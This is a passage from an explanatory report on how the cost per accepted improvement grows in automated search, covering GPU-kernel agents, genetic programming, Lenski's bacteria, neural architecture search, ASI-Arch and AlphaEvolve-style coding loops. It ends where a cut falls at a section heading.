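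The evidence on later rounds is mixed. *KernelFoundry* reports two long runs in which the agent was still finding faster kernels after 80 of 100 rounds, particularly when the system also revised the agent's instructions. *KernelBenchX* (2026) reports that later rounds mostly repaired broken code. Over successive rounds, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while their average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times. Among 352 revisions by one agent, the most common outcomes were no substantial change and a fix to bounds-checking code, and rewrites aimed at speed were rare.

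Kernels that became correct in the first round of repairs averaged a speedup of only 1.16 times, so adding them pulled that average down. Unlike a best-so-far curve, an average over correct kernels can fall even when every individual task stays the same or improves. *KernelBenchX* predicts that more rounds won't reverse the decline, but a few rounds are weak evidence for that.

A lax test can also make the cost per accepted change look lower than it is. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an output of all zeros passes KernelBench's correctness check on 4 of 60 basic problems. With separate verification, the best model tested produced real speedups on 22 of 56 problems, with a median speedup of 1.235 times.

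Even a real kernel speedup may do little for a whole model's run time, because the kernel accounts for only part of it. Agarwal and colleagues found that in recommendation systems, new kernels could replace code that takes up to 58.2% of the run time. Their agent beat the existing code on 41.7% of recommender problems, with a median speedup of 1.552 times, which saves 36% of a kernel's run time. Multiplying the three percentages gives an expected saving of 8.6% of the whole system's run time.

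The estimated realistic gain for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, is roughly 1%. Highly tuned libraries for matrix multiplication and attention already account for 80–86% of the run time, and the remaining share shrinks as models grow. The estimate assumes that agents don't change those libraries, but AlphaEvolve, Google's code-writing search system, had already sped up both matrix multiplication and attention kernels in 2025.

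## What do genetic programming and laboratory evolution show over long runs?

Most autotuning runs end within hours or days, often too soon to tell whether gains have stopped or only become rare. Genetic programming and laboratory evolution experiments have run for much longer. William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, has evolved programs for up to a million generations. The biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of bacteria in 1988, and their descendants were still evolving under the same conditions more than 35 years later.

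Langdon uses genetic programming, which Koza and Poli's *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* describes as a way to discover programs automatically using the principles of Darwinian evolution. A run starts with a population of random programs, often several thousand. Each program is usually a tree, with inputs and constants at the tips, operations such as addition at the branching points, and the output at the root. The system scores every program on a set of test cases and breeds the next generation from the better ones. In tournament selection, for example, it picks a few programs at random and uses the best as a parent. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with new random code. Each new program counts as one trial, and each new best program counts as an accepted change.

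### Computational effort

John Koza, who popularised the method in the early 1990s, measured the difficulty of a problem by its computational effort. This is the number of programs a system must process to solve the problem with a given probability, usually 99%. Any single run may fail, so the measure counts repeated independent runs. If each run succeeds with probability *P*, then *R* runs all fail with probability (1 − *P*)^*R*. Setting that to 1% gives the number of runs needed. With a population of *M* programs and *G* generations per run:

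**computational effort = M × G × ln 0.01 / ln(1 − P)**

Koza rounded the number of runs up and chose the *G* that made the total smallest.

*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) gives success rates for evolving a program that produces the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. With a population of 2,000, 1.3% of runs succeeded. With 50,000, about 47% succeeded within 50 generations. If the smaller runs also lasted 50 generations, a 99% chance of at least one success would take 352 small runs (about 35 million programs) or 8 large ones (about 20 million). The larger population therefore needs fewer programs in total, although each run uses 25 times as many.

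Computational effort measures the computation needed for a complete solution, so it can't show whether the last part of the solution took more computation than the first. Koza's later work gives some idea of what happened as problems got harder. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that met at least one of eight standards, such as matching a patented invention. Koza's group produced 28 of them on five computer systems between 1987 and 2002.

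| System | Years | Relative computing power | Human-competitive results | Hardest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Simple discrete data |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | 20th-century patented inventions |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits including physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium IIs | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | 21st-century patented inventions |

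On the largest system, runs of about four weeks instead of the usual three or four days also produced two new inventions, for which the group received a patent.

Koza concluded that genetic programming can turn exponentially growing computing power into better results. His figures also suggest that each later result took far more computing. The Pentium system had about 1,500 times the power of the transputers but produced results only nine times as fast (12 in roughly two years, compared with 2 in roughly three). If both systems ran constantly, computing per result rose more than a hundredfold. The later problems were much harder, so this increase doesn't show that the same result came to need more computing. Koza also warns that comparisons of computer time are rough, partly because most of that time went to simulating the designs.

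### A million generations

In Langdon's experiments, the problem stays fixed. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved programs to match the curve *x*⁶ − 2*x*⁴ + *x*² at 48 points. They scored each program by its average error, which can keep shrinking almost indefinitely.

Ten runs with populations of 4,000 each produced between 389 and 3,583 successive improvements. The first run processed about 25 million programs in 6,370 generations and produced 2,139 improvements, or one for every 12,000 programs. Blind draws would have produced about 18 in the same number of trials. Most improvements were tiny. Langdon and Banzhaf describe typical progress as more than a thousand increasingly small steps, which become rarer but usually continue until near the end of the run.

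The score has to be fine enough to register such small steps. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes a similar experiment that Langdon ran earlier on a logic problem with only 65 possible scores. Those populations usually found a perfect answer quickly and then kept it for thousands of generations.

Eleven more runs on the polynomial used populations of just 48 programs so they could run longer. Four reached a million generations, or 48 million programs each, but found only 3 to 11 improvements because they got stuck on programs that returned the same number for every input. Another run with a population of 48 found 2,921 improvements, so chance also mattered a great deal, and the number of trials alone would have been a poor guide to a run's progress.

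Each trial also took more computation because the programs kept growing. In the first run, tree size increased about 250-fold between generations 10 and 1,000. Researchers call this growth bloat. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) explains that random changes more often damage a program than improve it. Code that does nothing absorbs some of those changes, so programs padded with it tend to have more offspring that match their score. The padding also makes improvements harder to find. In the formula *c/a + v*, bloat raises the cost per trial *c* and lowers the acceptance rate *a*.

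### Why deep changes disappear

Even a change to code that does run may have no effect on the output. Adding 3 and 5 gives 8, and so does adding 2 and 6, so swapping one pair for the other makes no difference to the rest of the program. Multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other number is. A change deep in a tree affects the output only if no operation between it and the root cancels it out.

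To measure how often a change inside a program affects its output, Langdon took ten Fibonacci programs that had evolved for 1,000 generations and altered the value computed at one point in the tree while the program ran. Langdon repeated this at every point and on every test, for a total of 9.7 million alterations, and 99.7% of them left the output unchanged. The share of alterations that still had an effect fell by 18–28% with each level of the tree they passed through. At that rate, between 1 in 400 and 1 in 22,000 would still have an effect after 30 levels.

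In the smallest tree, with 771 nodes, altering a computed value could affect some output at 7.5% of the points. In a tree with 53,305 nodes, this was true of only 0.03% of the points. Langdon did not alter the code itself, but argues that the effects of crossover and mutation fade in the same way. If so, random edits to the larger tree could improve its score at most about once in 3,000 tries. Adding tests may not help much, since Langdon (2022), in *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, reports that deep mutations seldom affected the score even with 1,501 test cases.

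The fading also reduces the computation each test needs. Langdon's newer software recalculates a changed program only up to the point where the change stops having an effect. By generation 1,000, it had to evaluate 2.9% of the instructions in the Fibonacci populations. This removes much of the extra computation caused by bloat, but most trials still provide no information about how to improve the program.

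Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) used this faster software in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* to rerun the polynomial problem for up to a million generations, and programs grew to more than two billion instructions. Improvements continued, but the depth of the programs limited them. Langdon and Banzhaf recommend replacing deep nesting with more open structures, and Langdon also suggests testing code closer to where it changes. Engineers do something similar when they test the parts of a program separately. A person or a language model can also choose edits that are likely to affect the output, so depth should limit random search most.

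Langdon's newest long experiment, *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026), evolves programs that are lists of instructions instead of trees to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The runs reached 100,000 generations and 4 million instructions, typically with hundreds of improvements in their later stages. Long programs again withstood most random changes. But almost all of their instructions moved information without losing any, so the information loss must happen in a small minority of them.

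### The price of a correct bug fix

Research on automated program repair has measured the cost of an accepted change in dollars. GenProg uses genetic programming to repair existing software. It copies, moves and deletes lines of code until the program passes the tests that exposed a bug and still passes its other tests. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for $8 each.

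Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined those patches in 2015. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016) gives their counts. GenProg had correctly fixed only 2 of the 105 bugs. For another 16, its patches passed the tests but were wrong. For the other 37 of the 55, its patches failed the tests but had been counted as passing because of errors in the testing software.

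At $8 each, 55 repairs cost about $440. Divided by two correct repairs, that is $220 each, more than 27 times the reported price. If *p* is the share of accepted changes that are correct, the general formula is:

**cost per correct change = (c/a + v) / p**

The $220 doesn't include the cost of paying people to separate the correct patches from the wrong ones. If the testing software had worked, it would have left 18 patches at about $24 each. If a programmer's review had then cost $30 per patch, each correct fix would have cost about $490, more than half of it for review.

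GenProg's search itself added little, since most of the patches that passed, including all the correct ones, only deleted part of the program's behaviour. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) recounts that Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only delete, and that it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg. A longer search would not have helped with some of the other bugs. Two later systems, SPR and Prophet, fixed bugs in the same set with patches that GenProg could not have built from its permitted edits.

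Language models have since taken over much of this work. A repair agent reads the bug report and the surrounding code, writes a patch, runs the tests and uses any error messages to revise it. In 2023, Chunqiu Steven Xia and Lingming Zhang reported that ChatGPT had correctly fixed 162 of 337 Java bugs for $0.42 each. That is about one five-hundredth of GenProg's corrected price, though the bugs and programming language were different. SWE-bench, a benchmark introduced the same year, is stricter than GenProg's evaluation because it checks patches with tests the agent hasn't seen. The agent therefore can't keep revising a patch until it passes them, though the tests can still miss mistakes.

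These prices are averages over separate bugs, so they don't show whether marginal costs were rising.

### Lenski's bacteria

The twelve populations in Lenski's long-term evolution experiment descend from one strain of *Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid with limited glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations as they grow back. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive. To measure fitness, they grow evolved bacteria in the same flask as a reference strain and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's.

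Early gains were large and came in visible steps, as *What is adaptation by natural selection?* recounts. Progress then slowed so much that the bacteria could have been approaching a limit. Michael Wiser and colleagues tested that idea in 2013 by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the formulas, in which *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

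**with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)**

**power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095**

The first curve can never exceed 1.7007. The power law also slows down, but it has no upper limit. The number of generations needed for each 1% gain can be calculated from each formula.

| Generations so far | Next 1%, power law | Next 1%, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 130 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
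| 50,000 | 5,500 | 22,000 |
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 130,000 |

At 10,000 generations, the two curves give almost the same marginal cost, even though only one has a limit. The costs differ fourfold by 50,000 generations and about twelvefold by 100,000.

The power law fitted the data much better than the curve with a ceiling. It also predicted later fitness accurately when Wiser and colleagues fitted it only to early data, such as the first 20,000 generations. The curve with a ceiling consistently underestimated the improvement.

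Lenski and colleagues then tested both forecasts on new measurements from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%. All nine populations improved, with an average gain of 5.1%.

Measuring such small gains took more than 1,100 competitions, each lasting three days. Even with about 40 competitions per sample, three of the nine populations had a 10,000-generation stretch in which the gain was not statistically significant. Small gains are also hard to detect late in a run of an improvement loop.

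The Barrick Lab, which now runs the experiment, reported in its newsletter, *80,000 Generations*, that the bacteria reached 80,000 generations in August 2024. The lab had not yet measured which population was fittest.

### How far does the biology carry over?

If we treat growth rate like efficiency and each generation as one unit of effort, the power law gives returns to research (*r*) of about 0.095. Doubling the ancestor's fitness would take about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years. That value of *r* is close to the upper end of the industrial estimates Kortum reports, but it is weak evidence about AI research because bacteria can't work out why a mutation helped or decide what to try next. Each of their trials also takes very few resources, since a flask holds hundreds of millions of cells.

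The reasons for the slowdown are more likely to apply elsewhere. Wiser and colleagues derived a power law from a model with two main causes. First, the same mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fitter, just as gains shrink near the optimum in Fisher's geometric model. Second, lineages with different helpful mutations compete, and because the bacteria don't exchange genes, one lineage's success can eliminate the other's improvement. Parallel research teams similarly waste effort when only one of several competing designs survives. An improvement loop can avoid some of that waste by combining changes from different branches.

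The search process also changed in several populations, which evolved much higher mutation rates early on. Their fitness then rose faster, as the model had predicted, but higher mutation rates explained only part of the differences between populations.

One population also evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which is in the liquid along with glucose but which neither the ancestor nor the other eleven populations can grow on. Lenski and colleagues left that population out of their later measurements because the standard fitness test no longer worked for it. Their power law therefore describes how the other populations improved at an existing task, and couldn't have predicted when a population would discover a new task.

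## Did neural architecture search get cheaper or more expensive per improvement?

Neural architecture search shows more than Langdon's programs or Lenski's bacteria about what happens when the search method improves, because researchers replaced the method several times between 2016 and 2019 while competing on the same benchmark. The programs and bacteria evolved by much the same process throughout.

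A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, the operation each layer performs and the connections between them. In neural architecture search, an algorithm proposes an architecture, trains a network with it, scores the network on held-out examples and uses the score to choose what to try next. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) made the approach popular. It used a second neural network, called the controller, to specify each architecture one choice at a time. Reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to accurate networks.

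"Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" (2016) reports a test of a controller that designs neural networks, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The controller tried 12,800 layouts on 800 GPUs, and the final network misclassified 3.65% of the test images. That was 0.09 percentage points better than one version of DenseNet, a similar network designed by people. Another version of DenseNet, with a type of layer that the controller's network lacked, had already reached an error rate of 3.46%.

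### The price of a tenth of a point

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, shrank the problem by searching only for the design of a small block, or cell, and letting people decide how many copies to stack. They called the result NASNet. In 2018, another Google team searched almost the same space of cells with an evolutionary algorithm and called its result AmoebaNet. ENAS and DARTS, also from 2018, greatly reduced the compute needed per trial by sharing weights between networks. GDAS, the method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019), did the same.

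The table uses the hardware figures that *NSGA-Net* (2018) lists for AmoebaNet, ENAS and DARTS. The last column gives each search's GPU-days per 0.1 percentage point of improvement over the 3.74% error of Zoph and Le's DenseNet comparison. Every network below the first row has only 2.5 to 4.6 million parameters and was trained with cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image.

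| Search | GPU-days | Networks trained | Error | GPU-days per 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 22,400 | 12,800 | 3.65% | 25,000 |
| NASNet, 2017 | 2,000 | about 20,000 | 2.65% | 180 |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | 3,150 | about 20,000 | 2.55% | 260 |
| ENAS, 2018 | under 0.7 | shared weights | 2.89% | 0.08 |
| DARTS, 2018 | 1.5–4 | shared weights | 2.76% | 0.4 |
| GDAS, 2019 | under 0.2 | shared weights | 2.82% | 0.02 |

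Search compute per unit of improvement fell about a millionfold from the first row to the last, but better search methods explain only part of the drop. Without cutout data augmentation, the small NASNet's error was 3.41%, which reduces its lead over DenseNet to 0.33 points and raises its search compute per unit of improvement from 180 GPU-days to about 600. GPUs also got faster over these years, which the table doesn't adjust for.

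The last column is also an average from a fixed starting point, and the compute needed to beat the best earlier network is very different. The largest NASNet averaged 2.40% error over five training runs, against 2.56% for the best human design with cutout. That is about 1,250 GPU-days per tenth of a point. AmoebaNet then beat the small NASNet by 0.10 points using 3,150 GPU-days, or about 1,200 per tenth if we compare the largest versions of each. ENAS, DARTS and GDAS were designed mostly to reduce search compute. They greatly reduced the GPU-days needed to reach a given error rate, but none of them beat NASNet or AmoebaNet at this size.

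These gains are also close in size to the variation between runs. The largest NASNet's average error was only 0.16 points below the human design's, while its best single run reached 2.19%, 0.21 points below that average.

The CIFAR-10 results understate what NASNet achieved, because its cell also worked on ImageNet, a much larger set of images. There it classified 82.7% correctly, compared with 81.5% for the best published human design. An unpublished human design had matched NASNet, but it used more computation.

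### What weight sharing made cheaper

Zoph and Le's loop trained every network from scratch and discarded its weights after scoring it. ENAS trains one large network that contains every permitted layout, then scores each layout by switching off the rest of the network and reusing the existing weights. DARTS runs all the candidate operations at once, tunes the strength of each by gradient descent and keeps the strongest. NASNet's search used about 3,000 times as many GPU-days as ENAS and at least 500 times as many as DARTS, so the reduction was roughly a thousandfold.

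In the cost formula *c/a + v*, weight sharing lowers *c*, the cost of a trial, but not *v*, the cost of confirming a result. Training DARTS's chosen cell from scratch took about 1.5 GPU-days, more than twice as long as ENAS's entire search. Weight sharing also adds no new operations or connections to the search space, so the best cell in it stays the same.

Scores from shared weights are also less reliable. In 2019, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues compared the rankings from shared weights with the rankings after full training, and found that weight sharing changed the order enough to make the search less effective. They also found that the leading search methods did no better on average than picking layouts at random from the same space.

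Li and Talwalkar (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. Their random search with shared weights averaged 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, close to DARTS's 2.76% and slightly better than ENAS's 2.89%. They also examined 12 recent papers and found that none could be reproduced exactly, because no team that released its code had also released its random seeds. Most papers reported only the best network, apparently from a single search. If a team needs several searches to get one good network, the cost of that network should include all of them.

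### The best-so-far curves of NAS-Bench-101

Google researchers made these comparisons much easier in 2019 by training every network in a small search space and publishing the results as a lookup table, NAS-Bench-101. The table covers 423,624 networks, according to the survey *AutoML* (2019). *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reports that building it took 120 years of computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anyone can now simulate a search in seconds and repeat it hundreds of times.

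In the original comparison, evolution and two model-based methods pulled ahead of random search after about 25 networks. They reached random search's final result about five times faster and then kept improving. The choice of search method therefore matters in this space, and Yu's result shouldn't be read as a general law. But a fivefold saving is small next to the growth in the number of networks each new improvement requires as any of the searches goes on. After 1,000 random draws, about 420 networks better than the best one found remain on average, compared with about 42 after 10,000 draws, so the next improvement takes ten times as many draws to find.

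Some spaces are small enough to exhaust. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) has 15,625 possible cells, fewer than the number of networks that AmoebaNet's search trained.

### How much did people build into the space?

Zoph and Le's experiments let us separate the researchers' changes to the problem from the controller's choices. The error was 5.50% when the controller could not choose strides (how far a filter moves at each step) and 6.01% when it could. It fell to 4.47% after the researchers fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and had the controller design layers in blocks of three. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error by 0.82 percentage points to 3.65%, a reduction nine times the final lead over DenseNet.

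For NASNet, Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 permitted operations because they were already common in published networks. They found random search only slightly worse than reinforcement learning and concluded that the search space was well constructed. However, their curves suggest that reinforcement learning had a larger advantage. After 20 passes through the training images, its best network was more than one percentage point ahead of the best from random search. The well-constructed space probably accounts for most of the networks' performance, with reinforcement learning adding a smaller but real amount.

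A larger search space contains more good designs, but a given search method won't necessarily find them. Ci, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* that enlarging the space did not improve the results of DARTS and two other methods, and sometimes made them worse.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, took this much further by evolving whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, starting from empty programs. On small image-classification tasks, it rediscovered two-layer neural networks and the standard way of training them, then added refinements such as averaging the weights over time.

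Good programs are extremely rare in a space like that. Real and colleagues reported that even on trivial tasks as few as one candidate in 10¹² might work. Their system could test about 10,000 programs a second on one processor core, so each trial took very little compute, but blind search would still need about three years on one core to find a single success. NASNet's search started with convolutions, pooling and gradient descent, which people had already found. Its 2,000 GPU-days covered only the last step of a search that had taken the field decades.

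### ASI-Arch's straight line

A more recent result seems to contradict the pattern of rising costs. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a loop in which language models design new architectures. The number of discoveries grew linearly with compute, which the paper calls "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself".

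ASI-Arch designs language models that use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory of the text so far, so computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. One language model proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains and debugs it, and a third analyses the result. The loop can also use lessons extracted from nearly 100 papers. Unlike NASNet's controller, it isn't limited to a preset list of operations.

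The loop first ran 1,773 trials on models with 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet, the human design the loop started from, on both loss and test scores. The team then trained about 400 of the designs at 340 million parameters and counted 106 as state of the art. Each stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours, so each state-of-the-art design took about 190 GPU-hours to find. The number of these designs grew in a straight line with compute, so the compute per design barely changed during the run.

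But to count as a discovery, a design had to beat fixed baselines, not earlier discoveries. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports on the same search, describes 105 designs that "surpassed the DeltaNet baseline". A loop that learns nothing has the same chance of beating a fixed baseline on every trial, so its discovery count also rises in a straight line. Yet designs that beat all earlier ones become increasingly rare, with about eight expected in 1,773 random trials. The straight line is therefore compatible with a steeply rising cost per accepted change.

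The simplest reading of the straight line is that a searcher of roughly constant ability had a large supply of modestly better designs to find. The line should have bent downwards if the loop had been running out of designs good enough to accept, and upwards if the loop had become much better at searching as its records accumulated. The designs counted aren't simply duplicates, because the loop rejected proposals that looked too much like earlier ones, although the list does include FusionGate-X, FusionGate-XL and FusionGate-XR.

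The score that guided the search flattened, which Liu, Nan and colleagues attribute to a formula that compresses large gains. They report that the average loss and test results of the 50 best designs kept improving. This is weaker evidence against a plateau than it seems, because the top 50 of a growing pool will usually improve even under blind search. A curve of the single best design, re-tested at the larger size, would have been stronger evidence.

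### How large were the gains?

The team trained five designs for longer, on 15 billion tokens (pieces of text). The best averaged 48.51% across eight tests. Among the human designs in the comparison, Mamba2 averaged 47.84%, Gated DeltaNet (an improved version of DeltaNet) 47.32%, and DeltaNet itself 46.54%. All five of the team's designs outscored all three human designs, which would be surprising if the selection had been pure luck.

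The margins are still small. More than half of the best design's lead over DeltaNet comes from one test of yes-or-no questions, on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that comparisons between architectures are "often dominated by noise and randomness" even with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, well above ASI-Arch's scale. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), a comparison on one random seed exaggerated the gap because that seed was unusually lucky for the new design and unusually unlucky for the baseline.

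Model size may also explain some of the gain. Most of the designs ASI-Arch generated had 400 to 600 million parameters, while DeltaNet's configuration had 340 million, although the team removed the largest designs before re-testing. The team also did not compare the designs' speed, so some may have scored better by doing more computation per token. A forum post, *asi arch does this hold up*, adds that a language model's rating of each design made up a third of the score guiding the search, which could reward persuasive descriptions.

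### A stricter search in 2026

No independent team seems to have published a rerun of ASI-Arch. The closest work is *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search on the same kind of problem with a different system. Sixteen agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took turns proposing designs. Each had its own scientific background, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept its own notes. The loop rewarded an agent only for beating the best design known when its turn began.

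The tests were also fairer because every design got the same amount of training computation, so slower designs saw less text. The loop rejected any design that took 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline. Each trial trained a 150-million-parameter model on about 15 billion tokens, using roughly 100 times as much computation as one of ASI-Arch's first-stage trials. Weight sharing had cut the computation per trial about a thousandfold, and this team gave up much of that kind of saving to get results it could trust.

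Out of 80 attempts, 63 produced a trained model. The best, from attempt 68, raised the retrieval score, which measures how well a model finds a fact in a long text, from the baseline's 29% to 50% on the quick test used during the search. On the full test, which requires the model to write out the answer, the score rose only from 26% to 30%. Common-sense reasoning improved slightly on the quick test and got slightly worse on the full one. At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design beat the baseline in every category, but its lead in retrieval shrank to 0.4 points.

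Liu, An and colleagues also ran the search without the scientific backgrounds, using the same language model, training budget and tests. That run found its best design at attempt 22 and did not improve on it in 58 more attempts. Its best combined score was 0.54, on a scale where the baseline is zero, while the run with the backgrounds reached 1.04. There was only one run of each kind, so chance could account for some of the difference, but the search space clearly still held better designs when the weaker run stopped improving.

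## How quickly do gains fall off when language models write the changes?

Language models wrote the code in both of those searches for linear-attention designs. A model trained on a vast amount of published code has already learned much of what earlier searches had to find by trial, so early gains can be very cheap. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, the blogger Dmytro describes trying OpenEvolve, an open-source search system, on a programming test that Anthropic once gave job applicants. The aim is to make a program finish in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro writing the changes, 15 trials made the program 68 times as fast for about $3, or roughly 50 cents per doubling of speed. Another 30 trials cost $6 and barely improved it.

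That run stopped near 2,160 cycles, but the program could still go much faster. Anthropic's notes on the test list 1,579 cycles for its newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, after two hours of searching, and 1,487 after 11.5 hours. The stronger model got well past the point where the weaker one stalled, but it also slowed down, removing only 6% of the remaining cycles in the last nine and a half hours.

### How the search works

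AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. A user gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and writes an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from its program database, which holds earlier candidates and their scores. The choice favours high scores but keeps some variety.
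2. It builds a prompt from the task description, the parent and a few other programs with their results.
3. A Gemini model replies with an edit, usually as passages of code to replace.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with quick tests so that bad candidates don't reach the slow ones.
5. The database stores the new program and its score for use in later prompts.

*TurboEvolve* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as producing one new program per cycle, so an invalid reply wastes a prompt, a model call and a test. Its own method asks the model for several different programs in one reply, so they share a single prompt.

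### How many samples does one problem take?

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used a weaker model to evolve one short function at a time. It needed around a million samples, each a program written by the model. Google DeepMind says thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve.

FunSearch tackled different problems from the newer systems, but three of the newer systems have all tried to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63586. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, reached 2.63598 with 150 samples. TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on its own attempts as it works, matched ShinkaEvolve's result. Its standard setting is 50 rounds of 512 samples, or 25,600 in total.

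The best and worst of these packings differ by less than 0.005%, so this problem can't show how costs grow over a long series of gains. The sample counts also leave out what people contributed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) notes that ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt contains the best known score and several expert hints about good arrangements. All three of the paper's ShinkaEvolve runs with that prompt found the 2.63598 packing, but only one in three did with a plainer prompt. If that rate is typical, finding the packing without the hints would take three runs on average instead of one.

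### What did AlphaEvolve gain for Google?

Google reported that AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have originally taken up about 5% of training time, so even eliminating its remaining running time would save only about another 4%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

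Google has not published how many samples or machine-hours these two results took, so outsiders can't work out their cost per 1% gain. Their success doesn't show that the searches used little computing, since 0.7% of Google's computing would offset a very large search.

### Inside 121 runs

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded whole searches, not just their final scores. They ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two other systems, GEPA and EvoX, on 6 mathematical tasks and 10 programming-contest problems. GEPA has the model write down lessons from earlier attempts, and EvoX changes its own search strategy during a run. The 121 runs had 100 iterations each and used five language models. They used 18,400 model calls and 355 million tokens to produce 10,672 different programs, or about 33,000 tokens per program.

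The best program appeared about three-quarters of the way through the median mathematical run, but only about halfway through on the contest problems. Blind sampling would also put the median at halfway, because the best of 100 independent draws is equally likely to come at any point. The later peaks in mathematics suggest that programs there built on earlier ones.

Most runs had a big success followed by a long stretch with little or no improvement. The winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests. A run therefore tried about 17 programs for each edit that led to the winner in mathematics, and about 25 in the contests. These are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether later edits took more tries than earlier ones.

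Acceptance rates don't help much in measuring how quickly gains fall off. GEPA kept 429 of its 2,137 programs, or 20%, using about ten model calls and 230,000 tokens per kept program. But GEPA compares each new program with its parent, so a kept program didn't necessarily set a new best score. The other three systems logged every program as accepted.

### Which edits paid off?

Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine overlapping types. Changes to numerical settings were the most common. Three rarer types were more likely than other edits to improve on the parent program. The odds were 3.58 times as high for adding or removing an outside software library, 1.61 times as high for making the code more efficient, and 1.55 times as high for replacing a core part of the algorithm.

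The figure for software libraries is the least reliable. It rests on 104 edits, and this was the only type that the model didn't label reliably in a hand check of 200 sampled edits. An edit can also beat a weak parent without setting a record, and in the paper's main example of a library edit, the parent was a placeholder only a few lines long. Changes to numerical settings weren't wasted effort, since they were more common among edits that set records than among edits in general.

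But much of that work didn't need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure fixed and let a standard statistical optimiser adjust the numbers. This took one model call to choose which numbers to adjust, then 24 tests. The optimiser improved 22 of the programs. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best scores the original runs eventually reached, and 13 equalled or beat those scores. Late gains in mathematics may therefore look expensive partly because the loop uses a costly language model for simple tuning.

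The models also kept restoring code they had removed. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. One search repeatedly removed and restored the same cooling rate, 0.99992. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, though some rise is likely anyway because deleted lines accumulate over a run.

Setting a record also depended partly on luck, since a good prompt alone usually wasn't enough to set it again. Pelleriti and colleagues took the prompts that had produced 36 record-setting programs and sent each one to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but their median score was only 76% of the original.

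Some gains also disappeared under a stricter test. The contest problems have private test cases that the search never uses. When the researchers re-scored 30 results on those cases, 9 were better than the starting program, 9 were worse and 12 were unchanged. If only the 9 better results count as improvements, the cost per improvement is more than three times the cost calculated from public scores.

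### Does evolution beat repeated sampling?

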